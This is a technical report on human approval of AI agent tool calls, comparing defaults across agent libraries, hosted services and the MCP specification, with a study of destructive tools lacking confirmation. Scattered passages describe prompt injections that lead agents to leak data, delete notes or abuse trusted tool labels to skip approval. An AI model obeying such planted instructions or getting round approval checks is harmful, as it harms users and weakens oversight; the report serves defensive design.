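The developer must also decide what the reviewer sees. By default, LangChain's approval request gives the tool name and raw arguments, which are complete but hard for non-programmers to read. Developers can write their own description instead. A sample in *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, LangChain's JavaScript reference, shows an email's recipient and subject but not its text. If prompt injection has led the model to paste private data into an email to a familiar colleague, a reviewer who sees only that description has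 no reason to refuse.

The state needs storage because holding a connection open until someone answers does not work well. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that looks after MCP, argues that tying an approval to a long-lived connection creates a server capacity problem. A developer who already runs a database can store the state there. A developer without one must set it up, keep it running and decide how long to keep the contents of unsent emails in it.

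The third requirement, someone to answer, is partly a matter of permissions. In a sample from the same JavaScript reference, a deletion tool is described as requiring a manager's approval, but that description is only text on the screen. The decision returned contains the type of answer and may also contain a message or new arguments, but it has no field for who answered. The developer has to notify the manager, check that the person answering is the manager, and prevent anyone else from resuming the thread.

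Timeouts are the easiest of the four to forget, because nothing visible goes wrong without them. LangGraph "waits indefinitely" for an answer. An unapproved email safely stays unsent, but the task never finishes and the user may not know why. Late approvals can also be dangerous. A reviewer who clears a backlog after three weeks may approve a payment that someone has since made by hand. LangChain advises developers to recheck facts such as prices and stock levels after a long pause, before the action goes ahead.

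Some platforms include tools for limiting how long an agent waits for approval. Temporal runs long-lived programs, and its sample *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels the action if the reviewer rejects it or the time runs out. The sample's timers survive a crash. In LangGraph, the developer could write a scheduled job that finds questions older than a day and rejects them. In either case the developer has to choose the limit, since a refund can wait longer than a reply to a customer who is still on the page.

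### Why "off" is the easy choice for a library author

How much work this takes depends on what the developer already has. TanStack, which publishes open-source libraries for web developers, estimates that putting one tool behind an approval takes about five minutes in its AI library "if you already have a chat route". Much of the work is already done in a chat application, which has a screen and usually a user in front of it. A service that sorts incoming email overnight has neither, so its developer would have to build an approval page, a notification and a timeout rule before the first question could reach anyone.

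A library can have only one default for both of these developers. If LangChain attached its middleware to every agent and required approval for every tool, each agent would need a checkpointer and a thread ID. A newcomer's program, copied from the shortest example in the manual, would stop at the first tool call and return a pending request that it had no code to handle. The overnight service would stop too, perhaps with nobody noticing until morning. If calls run by default, both programs work on the first try, and the library's maintainers get no complaints about the missing approvals.

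Unlike library makers, makers of finished products build the screen themselves and know whether a user will be there. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 production agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and found that 15 let users give approval while the agent runs. They counted any product with this feature, whether or not it was on by default, so their figure does not conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that 16 of 25 applications had no approval step by default.

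Even after the developer has built everything, users still have to answer the prompts. Wang and colleagues also note that a single request to Claude Code, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of them. A library that asked about every call would put this burden on users of any product whose developers had never considered which calls need approval.

LangChain 1.5.0 added `AutoModeMiddleware`, in beta, for runs with nobody present. It has a model classify tool calls and blocks those that look risky. This needs no screen, stored state or timeout, but no person approves anything, and the developer again has to choose which tools it covers.

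A library can also refuse the call when it has no screen on which to ask for approval, as Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK does for a developer's own tools. This requires no database and works at any hour. But a new tool does nothing until the developer has either allowed it or written the function that asks, so every developer has to do extra work at the start, even if their tools could do no harm.

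## Hosted agent services that ask for some tools and not for others

A hosted agent service runs the agent loop on the vendor's machines, whereas an agent library runs it inside the developer's program. The developer sends a task, and the vendor calls the model, forwards the tool calls and keeps the history. The vendor can store a paused run until someone answers, so pausing takes less work for the developer than it does with a library. Some hosted services pause by default for some tools but not for others.

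### Remote MCP servers in OpenAI's Responses API

Developers use the Responses API to send requests to OpenAI's models. A request can include the address of a remote MCP server, and OpenAI's machines then call the server's tools directly. Suppose the notes assistant's two tools, `list_notes` and `delete_note`, are on such a server, and the developer has supplied only its name and address. OpenAI describes what happens next:

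1. The API fetches the server's list of tools and records it in an item called `mcp_list_tools`.
2. The model calls `delete_note`. Instead of passing the call to the server, the API returns an `mcp_approval_request` item with the tool's name and arguments.
3. The developer's program obtains a decision and sends a new request containing an `mcp_approval_response` item, which carries the ID of the approval request.
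4. If the decision was yes, the API calls the server and returns an `mcp_call` item with the arguments it sent and the result it received.

The new request also includes the ID of the earlier response, so the API can continue the same conversation. Each approval covers one call, so if the model then tries to delete a second note, the program receives another approval request.

OpenAI describes this as approval "by you as the developer". The developer's program sends the answer, and nothing in the exchange shows whether a person saw the request.

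OpenAI chose this default more to prevent unwanted data sharing than to prevent damage. An MCP server supplies its own tool definitions, and these can include arguments for information that the developer using the server would not want to share. For example, a note-listing tool could have an argument for the user's home address, and the model might fill it in. The default therefore covers tools that only read as well as tools that delete.

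The developer changes the default with the `require_approval` setting. Every call waits for approval if the setting is `"always"` or left out, while `"never"` lets every tool on that server run without approval. The developer can also supply an object listing the tools to exempt, such as `list_notes`, and calls to the other tools still wait. OpenAI suggests skipping approvals once the developer trusts the server, so that calls finish sooner.

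### Examples that switch approval off

The first example in OpenAI's guide to this feature sets `require_approval` to `"never"` in all seven versions, from curl to Ruby. The guide's examples of filtering a server's tools, loading tools only when the model needs them, and reading a Google Calendar also set it to `"never"`.

OpenAI explains the choice for the first example. The server holds OpenAI's public documentation, needs no login and has only read-only tools. Nobody needs to approve a search of public web pages, and OpenAI tells developers to use approvals when they share sensitive data. That explanation doesn't fit the calendar example, which reads a user's private appointments. The calendar tools are also read-only, but anyone can send an invitation, and its text could contain a prompt injection.

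A developer who copies the first example and replaces the documentation server with the notes server gets an assistant that can delete notes without approval. Any tool that the server's author adds later will also run without approval. Deleting the `require_approval` line would restore the approval step, because approval is the default.

However, the short program would then stop working, because it prints the model's text answer, and with approvals on, the first response would contain an approval request instead. A sample that relied on the safer default would need more code, and library authors face the same difficulty.

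Data can also leak through tools that an approval step on MCP calls doesn't cover. OpenAI gives the example of a web page that instructs the model to look up a customer in a company's records and put the customer's email address in a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the address, even if the records tool can only read. A reviewer might approve the lookup because it looks harmless, and `require_approval` doesn't govern the web request that leaks the address. OpenAI recommends splitting such work into two requests, one with access only to web search and the other only to the internal records.

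### Claude Managed Agents

*Permission policies* describes two approval defaults for Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, which is in beta. The built-in toolset, which includes `bash` for running shell commands, defaults to `always_allow`, so its tools run as soon as the model calls them. Tools from MCP servers default to `always_ask`, so the session pauses for approval before each call.

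Anthropic says the stricter default keeps new tools on an MCP server from running in the developer's application without approval. If the author of the notes server added an `empty_notebook` tool, every call to it, including the first, would wait for approval, even if the developer didn't hear about the tool for weeks.

Developers can lose this protection by accident. Anthropic's sample for a GitHub server sets the whole server to `always_allow`, so any tool added to it later also runs without approval. A developer who finds the approval prompts tiresome could instead keep the server on `always_ask` and set only `list_notes` to `always_allow`. Both options take a few lines of configuration.

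When a call needs approval, the service sends the developer's program an event with the tool's name and input. The program replies with a `user.tool_confirmation` event that allows or denies the call, and a denial can include an explanation for the model. The session waits indefinitely for this reply, so the developer has to set any timeout.

Policy changes apply only to new sessions. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and the developer switches `bash` to `always_ask`, sessions already running keep the old policy, so the developer would have to end them as well.

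Anthropic also offers a policy called `auto`, under which the service evaluates each call before it runs. The service allows calls it determines to be safe, denies those it rates as high-risk, and pauses for approval when the evaluation is inconclusive. The developer's program cannot override a denial. In Anthropic's example, the service denies the command `rm -rf /workspace/reports`, which would delete a folder of reports. No toolset uses `auto` unless the developer selects it, so the same command would run under the built-in toolset's default policy.

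The `auto` evaluation takes into account what the user has asked for, but only in messages that the developer's program posts as the user. It does not treat text in a tool result or a web page as the user's intent, which helps against planted instructions. But Anthropic warns that if a support agent passes a customer's words along as user messages, those words can get a call allowed. It recommends `always_ask` for tools that such a customer shouldn't be able to run without review.

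None of the three policies applies to custom tools, which run in the developer's application. The service sends the call to the application and waits for a result, and the application decides whether to run the tool.

### The order of checks in the Claude Agent SDK

The Claude Agent SDK is a library, so its loop runs on the developer's side, but it offers a useful comparison because Anthropic treats shell commands differently there. Anthropic lists six checks that a tool call goes through:

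1. **Hooks.** The developer's own function can deny the call. If it allows the call, the next two checks still apply.
2. **Deny rules.** A matching rule blocks the call in every permission mode.
3. **Ask rules.** A matching rule sends the call to the `canUseTool` callback, even in `bypassPermissions` mode.
4. **Permission mode.** The `bypassPermissions` mode approves nearly every call that gets this far, and `acceptEdits` approves certain file operations. The default mode passes the call on.
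5. **Allow rules.** A matching rule approves the call. Calls that need no approval also go ahead here.
6. **The callback.** `canUseTool` decides whatever is left.

Without a callback, the SDK's default mode refuses any remaining tool calls. The command `rm -rf /workspace/reports` would therefore fail in a program with no permission settings, but the built-in toolset in Managed Agents would run it.

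Because the callback comes last, an earlier check can decide a call before the callback runs. Suppose a developer writes a `canUseTool` function that asks the user about every deletion, but also puts `delete_note` in `allowedTools`. The allow rule approves the call at the fifth check, and the user is never asked. The TypeScript version of the SDK prints a warning about this combination but doesn't block the call. A developer who wants to check every call, including those a rule would approve, has to use a hook.

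Besides edits, the `acceptEdits` mode approves `rm`, the command that deletes files, as long as the files are in the working directory or a folder the developer has added. Anthropic makes an exception for paths the software recognises as critical.

An application can also leave the default mode without a code change, because the SDK reads settings files as well as the program's own options, and those files can set the permission mode. A developer who tests the refusal on one computer may therefore get a different result on another.

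Anthropic's `dontAsk` mode, meant for unattended agents, denies every approval request without calling the callback. Tools listed as allowed still run, as do calls that need no approval. The mode is stricter than the default if the developer has written a callback, and nearly the same otherwise.

### OpenAI's Agents API

In September 2026, OpenAI released a second hosted service, the Agents API, as a public beta. It runs the same software as Codex, its coding agent. The first example in OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) connects the agent to an MCP server for monitoring data and specifies little more than the server's name and address. Given the same information, the Responses API would require approval for every call to that server.

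The Agents API runs MCP tool calls without waiting for a person to approve them. According to OpenAI's *MCP connections*, the service finds the server's tools, calls them and returns the results to the agent, and "your application does not need to handle each call". Developers can restrict the agent to certain tools with `allowed_tools`, or use `required` to stop the work if the server fails to start, but neither setting adds human approval.

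OpenAI's *Agents*, the API's technical reference, also lists no approval setting for MCP tools, which suggests that the guide didn't simply leave one out. The reference gives eight fields for an MCP tool, covering matters such as the connection and the login. Sessions have a status called `requires_action`, but it doesn't mean that an approval is pending. It means either that the agent is waiting for the developer's code to run a function and return the result, or that the machine where the agent runs commands has to reconnect. OpenAI's guide to managing sessions gives the same two causes.

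OpenAI has since added two other forms of approval, but neither makes an MCP call wait for a person. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on September 29 the API gained a hosted browser, with the developer's application handling approvals of website access. On October 30, eligible projects gained an optional setting, `auto_review`, that has a model approve or deny supported requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the corresponding feature in Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

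A developer who wants approval for deletions can make `delete_note` a function tool instead. As OpenAI's *Architecture* explains, the developer's code receives each function call, runs it and returns the result. That code can ask the user first and contact the notes server only if the user approves. If the code is offline, the agent may be left waiting, but the note won't be deleted. As in LlamaIndex, the developer has to write such a function for each server tool that needs approval. The agent also must not have the original tool, or the model could call it without approval.

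OpenAI's service handles shell commands the same way as MCP calls. It runs them directly in the agent's environment, without passing each one through the developer's application. That environment can be a sandbox that OpenAI manages, but OpenAI says it could also be the developer's own laptop, where a mistaken deletion would matter far more.

### Letta and agentOS

Letta, which also offers an API for running agents, sets approval defaults by where a tool runs. According to *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools*, tools on Letta's servers run without approval unless the developer marks them as requiring it. Letta calls tools that run in the developer's program "implicitly approval gated" because that program has to execute them.

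This uses the word "approval" loosely. The program can ask a person before running the function, as it can with OpenAI's function tools and Anthropic's custom tools. But the usual few lines of code run the function and return the result immediately, without anyone's approval.

Developers using Letta can set `default_requires_approval` on a tool, which applies to every agent that receives the tool afterwards. Agents that already have the tool keep using it without approval until the developer changes the setting for each one. A comment in Letta's sample code, "all agents using this tool will require approval", is easy to misread. It is true of the new agent that the sample creates, but Letta warns just above the sample that existing agents don't change.

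In Rivet's agentOS, which runs agents such as Pi inside virtual machines, an agent can request permission before an action. agentOS grants these requests by default, a policy that Rivet's *Approvals* calls `allow_all`. The alternatives are `ask`, which passes the request to the developer's application, and `reject_all`. The developer sets the policy when opening a session and can't change it afterwards.

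Under `allow_all`, agentOS neither reports permission requests to the application nor stores them, so there would be no record of them after an accident. A developer who writes code to listen for requests but forgets to set `ask` will never receive one, and could wrongly conclude that the agent has done nothing that needs permission. With `ask`, agentOS stores both the request and the answer.

Rivet's sample program for `ask` has the same weakness as the vendors' samples for libraries. When a request arrives, the program selects the option to allow the action once, without showing anything to a person.

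Rivet defends the default by treating approval as advisory. The virtual machine's permissions for files, networks and processes set the actual limits, and approving a request doesn't extend them. As with any sandbox, these limits don't protect data that the agent needs for its work.

### One vendor, different defaults

The table shows how each product handles a tool call when the developer has not configured approval. It includes the OpenAI Agents SDK, whose local default matches that of most libraries.

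| Product | Kind of tool | Written by | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API | On a remote MCP server | Server's author | Waits for approval |
| OpenAI Agents API | On an MCP server | Server's author | Runs |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | On a local MCP server | Server's author | Runs |
| Claude Managed Agents | On an MCP server | Server's author | Waits for approval |
| Claude Managed Agents | Built-in `bash` | Anthropic | Runs |
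| Claude Agent SDK | Shell command that changes files | Anthropic | Denied |
| Letta API | On Letta's side | Usually the developer | Runs |
| agentOS | Action for which the agent requests permission | Agent's author | Approved automatically |

In Managed Agents, whether a tool requires approval by default depends on who wrote it. Anthropic knows what its own `bash` tool does and controls when it changes, but it has no such knowledge of or control over a third party's MCP server. This is a good reason to require approval for the server's tools. It is a weaker reason to let `bash` run without approval, because the danger in a shell command comes from what the model writes in it.

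Who runs the tool helps explain why Anthropic's two products treat shell commands differently. Managed Agents runs them in an environment set up for the agent, while the Agent SDK may run them on a developer's computer that also holds unrelated files. Anthropic doesn't give this reason, but it fits the advice to skip approvals only in isolated environments.

Who wrote a tool and where it runs can't explain why OpenAI's two hosted services have different approval defaults. Both could call the same notes server at the same address from OpenAI's machines, sending data to the same third party. OpenAI's warning about what a server's tool definitions might request applies equally to both. The Agents API is for agents that work for hours or days, and frequent approval requests would delay them. But Anthropic's Managed Agents also has long sessions, and it still requires approval for MCP tools by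 default.

Developers who move an agent from the Responses API to the Agents API may not notice that the approval default is different. An application that relied on the Responses API's default has no `require_approval` line to carry over. In the Agents API, `delete_note` can run without approval once the developer supplies the same server's name and address. If the old application had a screen for approval requests, the first sign of the change would be that no requests appear there.

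## What the Model Context Protocol asks for and what it enforces

The MCP specification recommends, but does not strictly require, that a person be able to refuse tool calls, and a tool server can't detect whether an application allows this. Applications can therefore have different defaults. For example, when a model calls a tool that deletes a note on an MCP server, OpenAI's Responses API waits for approval by default, while a program using the OpenAI Agents SDK deletes the note without it.

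### SHOULD, MUST and "must"

According to the tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. Applications SHOULD also make clear which tools the model can use, show when it calls one, and present confirmation prompts. Developers can design the user interaction themselves, because "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

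The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, defines the capitalized words MUST and SHOULD in a document called BCP 14. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside if they have a good reason and have weighed the consequences. The developer of a service that sorts email overnight, when nobody is there to ask, might have such a reason. A developer who imported a library with approvals off and never thought about the matter has not weighed the consequences.

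The specification's overview page asks for user consent before every tool call but doesn't formally require it. It says "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, and the page explains that such words have their BCP 14 meaning only in capitals. MCP's maintainers add that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that implementors SHOULD build consent into their applications.

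The sentence also doesn't specify how often a host has to ask. An application could ask once, when the user connects the notes server, and treat that as consent for every later deletion.

The security checklist on the tools page sets stricter requirements for servers than for clients, the parts of a host that talk to servers. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit how often tools run and sanitise outputs. Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. A notes server must therefore check that the user has permission to delete a note, but the checklist doesn't strictly require anyone to confirm the deletion with the user.

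MCP's maintainers do use MUST for consent elsewhere. Under SEP-1024, an MCP proposal on installing tool servers on the user's computer, the client MUST display the exact command it will run and stop if the user doesn't approve. The client needs this approval once per server, whereas an agent may call tools dozens of times in one task. Requiring approval for every call would also rule out agents that run unattended.

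### Four revisions, one recommendation

The Model Context Protocol specification's wording on human oversight has not changed since the first revision, and the overview's sentence on consent also dates from that revision (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The features around them have changed a good deal.

| Revision | A person who can deny tool calls | Additions that affect approval |
|---|---|---|
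| November 2024 | SHOULD | First revision |
| March 2025 | SHOULD | Tool annotations |
| November 2025 | SHOULD | Elicitation (since June 2025), now also through a web page |
| July 2026 | SHOULD | Host declares its capabilities in every request; new error if one is missing |

The March 2025 edition of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* introduced a binding rule that clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The July 2026 revision rebuilt much of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major changes, including a new way for servers to ask users questions, but none alters the recommendation on human oversight.

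### What the server receives

When the notes assistant deletes a note, its host sends the server a message like this one, which follows the July 2026 format:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_note",
    "arguments": { "title": "old draft" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
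        "name": "notes-assistant",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The message contains the tool's name, its arguments and some information about the host, but no field for approval. The host would send the same message whether the user had read the title and clicked "Approve" or the host had forwarded the call without asking anyone. If the model followed the planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025", the message would differ only in the title and its ID.

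A record of approval would most naturally go in the `_meta` section. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists the keys that MCP reserves there, which cover progress reports, the protocol version, the host's name and capabilities, logging, subscriptions and tracing. Developers can add their own keys, so a company that runs both the host and the server could add one for approval, but developers of other servers would have no reason to check for it.

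MCP's maintainers advise against having a server skip its own approval question because `clientInfo` names an application that always asks its users. The host supplies that name itself, and nothing in the protocol verifies it. Since July 2026, servers have also had to process each request independently, so they must not infer approval from earlier requests on the same connection.

Every request has to include the protocol version. A server can check for it, and MUST reject the request with error `-32602` if it is missing. But a server can't tell from a request whether a person approved it, and changing SHOULD to MUST on the tools page would not change that. The stronger word would still be useful to a customer or auditor who examines the host.

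### Tool annotations and their defaults

Servers can attach annotations to their tools to help hosts decide when to ask. In a post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the default for each of the four that describe a tool's behaviour:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | `false` |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | `true` |
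| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | `false` |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | `true` |

Under the defaults, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as one that could destroy data. This protects users if the notes server leaves `delete_note` unlabelled. But a host that applies the defaults would also treat an unlabelled `list_notes` as destructive and ask before listing notes. Many servers have no annotations.

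Developers can easily reverse the default by accident:

```
# Doesn't ask about an unlabelled delete_note
ask = (destructiveHint == true)

# Applies the specification's defaults
ask = (readOnlyHint != true) and (destructiveHint != false)
```

The first check has the same gap as a LangChain map that lists only tools labelled destructive. A missing label is neither true nor false, so the deletion goes ahead. The reference for the Model Context Protocol's C# library gives the default of `DestructiveHint` as true, but the property can also be empty, so the same mistake is possible there.

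Annotations are only as reliable as the server that supplies them. A malicious server could label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files, and an honest author could mislabel one by mistake. MCP's maintainers debated whether such labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, questioned how a host could use information it can't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. The maintainers settled on calling all annotations hints and letting each host decide how much weight to give them.

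The cautious defaults make it more important whether a host can trust a server's labels. If a host already asks for approval of unlabelled tools, labelling `delete_note` as destructive changes at most the wording of the warning. Only `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: false` change whether the host asks, and both lead it to ask less. A host that accepts these labels from any server lets the server's author switch off the approval step.

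The specification doesn't define what makes a server trusted. A company can reasonably trust the labels on servers it runs itself. But according to the March 2026 post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. A user who installs a notes server to try it out may therefore cause the client to trust its labels, without knowing that they exist.

Even an accurate label can miss a danger. In Yao and colleagues' attack tests, the planted instruction came from `list_notes`, which really was read-only, so a host could sensibly run it without asking for approval. The danger also depends on which other tools the agent has. The maintainers cite an attack that combined a malicious calendar invitation, an MCP calendar server and a tool for running code. The calendar tool's label alone could not have shown that this combination was dangerous.

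They also describe a split among MCP's users that may help explain why the protocol requires so little. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while businesses want more detailed annotations than MCP offers.

### How a server asks the user

A server that doesn't want to rely on the host's own approval step can use elicitation. The host has to declare this capability first, as in the example message, where `"elicitation": {}` means that it can show the user a form. When the call to delete "old draft" arrives, the server keeps the note for now and replies:

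```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete the note 'old draft'?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
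            },
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "..."
  }
}
```

The host shows the form, then sends the `delete_note` call again with a new ID, the user's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three possible answers:

- **`accept`**: the user submitted the form.
- **`decline`**: the user explicitly refused.
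- **`cancel`**: the user closed the form without choosing, for example by pressing Escape.

With a form like this one, the server has to check that the "confirm" box is ticked as well as that the response is `accept`, because a user who presses "Submit" with the box unticked has accepted the form but not the deletion. Hosts SHOULD also fill in the default value beforehand, so if the server's author had set it to `true`, the user would see a box that is already ticked.

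The server also has to make sure that the answer belongs to the right call. It may have kept no record of the question, since the `requestState` field lets it work without one. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends that servers put the user's identity, an expiry time and a digest of the original arguments in this field, protected against tampering. The digest prevents a "yes" to deleting "old draft" from authorising the deletion of "tax records 2025". These measures don't stop someone from using the same approval twice, so a server that needs single-use approvals has to keep track of them.

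Even then, the server receives only what the host reports. *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the description of this exchange on the official Model Context Protocol site, has the client gather the information "from the user or other sources". An `accept` is supposed to mean that a user approved, but a program could return it automatically, just as several vendors' sample programs approve calls without asking anyone.

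Elicitation's URL mode avoids this by sending the user to a web page, where they interact with the server directly. MCP's maintainers intend it mainly for passwords, payments and logins to other services. In this mode, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the page, so a server that treated it as approval to delete the note would do so before the user had read the question.

The rules for displaying these questions have become stricter. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), from the June 2025 revision, specifies that applications SHOULD make clear which server sent the question and let users decline and cancel. By July 2026, both had become MUST requirements. They apply only to hosts that declare support for elicitation. The protocol only recommends that a host ask the user questions of its own.

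### When the host cannot ask

If a host doesn't declare support for elicitation, the server MUST NOT send it the question. Yao and colleagues observe that the specification doesn't settle whether the server should then delete the note or refuse.

The July 2026 revision narrows this gap. If a request "requires a capability" that the host hasn't declared, the server MUST return a new error, `-32021`. The example in the Model Context Protocol schema, the formal definition of its messages, is a missing elicitation capability. But the server's author decides whether deleting a note requires confirmation, so either of these designs is possible:

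```
# Confirmation is required
if host has not declared elicitation:
    return error -32021

# Confirmation is optional
if host has not declared elicitation:
    remove the note from storage
```

The specification therefore defines how a server refuses, but not when it should. If a host declares elicitation and then fails to relay the question, servers MUST handle the failure, but the text doesn't specify whether they should refuse or proceed. Yao and colleagues found that most servers that ask before destructive actions have at least one tool for such actions that still runs without a person's answer when the host can't relay the question.

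Refusing is safer, but it can block deletions that the user has already approved. If the host shows its own approval dialog but doesn't support elicitation, the server returns an error even after the user clicks "Approve", because it receives no record of that approval. If the host also supports elicitation, the user has to answer twice.

### Proposals to let hosts declare approval

To solve this, Yao and colleagues propose a capability that lets a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then accept calls from hosts that make this declaration, and refuse calls only when nobody has been asked to approve them.

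Developers could put such a declaration in the `extensions` field, which the July 2026 revision added to the host's capabilities for optional features. Hosts now send their capabilities with every request, so a host could make the declaration only for calls that a person has approved. That would be more informative than a general statement about the application, which would remain even after the user had chosen "always allow" and stopped seeing approval prompts. The server would have to trust the host, as it already does when it accepts an answer to a form.

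MCP's maintainers don't yet appear to be working on a way for a host to declare that it obtained approval. The *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, lists four draft proposals: checks before a tool runs, labels for trust and sensitivity, a broader set of annotations, and model preferences for tools. Judging by their titles, none would let a host do this. However, the group lists the relationship between annotations and human oversight as an open question.

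Another proposal, IETF's *CHEQ* (2025), would handle confirmation in a separate protocol. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit and that isn't a standard. One of its examples shows why a declaration of approval would need a precise definition. After a long conversation about flights, a user tells an agent to "go ahead and book it", and the agent books business class although the user wanted coach. The user approved a booking but never saw the tool call that bought the ticket.

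## Confirmation steps written into tool servers

A tool server carries out deletions itself, so it could require a person's approval regardless of which library or application calls it. But Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of the destructive tools in MCP's official registry, a public directory of tool servers, have no confirmation step in the server. Most of the rest let the model that made the call confirm it.

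The study counts a tool as destructive if any call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. This broad definition includes both a tool that posts to a chat channel and one that drops a database, though a missing confirmation matters far more for the second.

### How the researchers sampled the registry

The registry linked to 29,242 GitHub repositories. Yao and colleagues kept the 17,554 that were public, not archived, not forks (copies) of another repository, and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 with the most stars and drew 800 at random from the rest. They read the code but did not run it.

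The researchers' script, which they call the extractor, found 16,711 tools in these repositories. It flagged a tool as possibly destructive if, for example, its name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send", its description warned that the action was permanent, or its code contained a confirmation check. The researchers set aside 100 tools they had used to develop the script, which left 1,895 flagged tools. They selected 366 of these for closer reading, spread across the kinds of confirmation the script had detected.

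Two language models from different vendors then classified each tool independently. Their answers matched in 89% of cases on whether a tool was destructive and in 95% on the kind of confirmation. After a third model settled the disagreements, 269 tools were classified as destructive.

Two people checked 60 of the tools, also without seeing the models' answers, and chose the same kind of confirmation as the models for 58. They agreed with the models less often about what counts as destructive, matching them on 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had labeled an action destructive and the people considered it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools, but it would change the share of flagged tools with each kind of confirmation by only a few percentage points.

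The researchers also tested the models on code with known answers. They rewrote the confirmation code or labels of 20 tools in copies of real servers, sometimes hiding the change in a helper function, and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models classified all 50 cases correctly.

### Five kinds of confirmation

For the `delete_note` tool, the five kinds that Yao and colleagues distinguish would look like this:

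```
# No confirmation
delete_note(title): remove(title)

# Destructive label only
delete_note(title) [destructiveHint = true]: remove(title)

# Flag that the model can set
delete_note(title, confirm): if confirm: remove(title) else: return "Set confirm=true"

# Asks the user, but fails open
delete_note(title): if host_cannot_ask or user_approves(): remove(title)

# Asks the user, and fails closed
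delete_note(title): if host_can_ask and user_approves(): remove(title)
```

A server that gets a human's answer through another channel, such as an approval web page, also belongs in the last group if it refuses to run the tool without that answer. The table gives the estimated share of destructive tools in each group.

| Confirmation in the server | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 43–88% |
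| Destructive label only | 20% | 6.1–44% |
| Flag that the model can set | 8.9% | 4.4–16% |
| Asks, fails open | 0.2% | Not reported |
| Asks, fails closed | 0.5% | Not reported |

The headline figure of 90% is the sum of the top two rows, with an interval of 82 to 95%. It includes cases with only a label, because the server still deletes the note without asking for confirmation.

Labels can also fail to flag dangerous tools, as MongoDB's *Security, Governance, and Auditability* explains for the company's own database server. The tool `atlas-create-access-list` is labeled non-destructive because it only adds an entry, but that entry can open a database cluster to every address on the internet. The `aggregate` tool is labeled read-only, but a query can include a stage that overwrites a whole collection. A host that follows the specification's cautious defaults would run both tools without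 asking for confirmation if it trusted the labels. MongoDB tells customers to limit the agent's permissions instead.

The shares describe what servers do by default, so a confirmation step that an operator has to turn on is counted as no confirmation. *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls*, from Couchbase, another database company, describes one such step. The operator lists the tools that need confirmation, and the list is empty by default. Even with `delete_document_by_id` on the list, the model can delete the same document through the general query tool without confirmation, so an operator who wants to protect documents has to list every tool that can delete them.

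### Why the interval is wide

The extractor missed most destructive tools. Yao and colleagues had the two models list every tool in a sample of 40 of the 1,000 repositories. The models found 319 destructive tools, of which the extractor had flagged only 54. It had missed 131 entirely and found another 134 without classifying them as destructive. Many servers register their tools through a wrapper or generate them from a table, and a script that matches familiar patterns can easily miss these tools.

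None of the 265 missed tools prompted the user. The study classified 193 as having no confirmation, 60 as having only a label and 12 as having a confirmation flag. Among only the tools the extractor picked out, 28% had a confirmation flag and roughly 70% had no confirmation in the server. Adding the missed tools changed these shares considerably, partly because the extractor picked out tools whose code contained a confirmation check and so overrepresented them.

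The 90% estimate therefore depends heavily on 40 repositories, and the missed tools came from only 17 of them. Yao and colleagues calculated the interval by redrawing the repositories at random 2,000 times and recomputing the shares. If a redraw leaves out a repository with dozens of similar tools, the result can change a lot. The split between "none" and "label only" is especially unstable, probably because an author who labels one tool tends to label them all. The total is steadier, staying between 87% and 91% when any one of the 17 repositories is left out.

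The estimate also gives most weight to obscure servers. For the flagged tools, the calculation works as follows:

```
weight of a tool = (repositories in its group / repositories sampled from it)
                 x (flagged tools of its kind / tools of that kind read closely)

share of a kind  = total weight of destructive tools of that kind
                   / total weight of all destructive tools
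```

A tool that the extractor judged to have no confirmation has a weight of (17,354 / 800) × (404 / 71), or about 123, if it came from the 800 random repositories. If it came from the 200 most-starred repositories, all of which are in the sample, its weight is 1 × (356 / 51), or about 7. This weighting is right for describing the registry, where most servers have few stars. It doesn't give the share of destructive calls that run without confirmation, because popular servers presumably handle far more calls.

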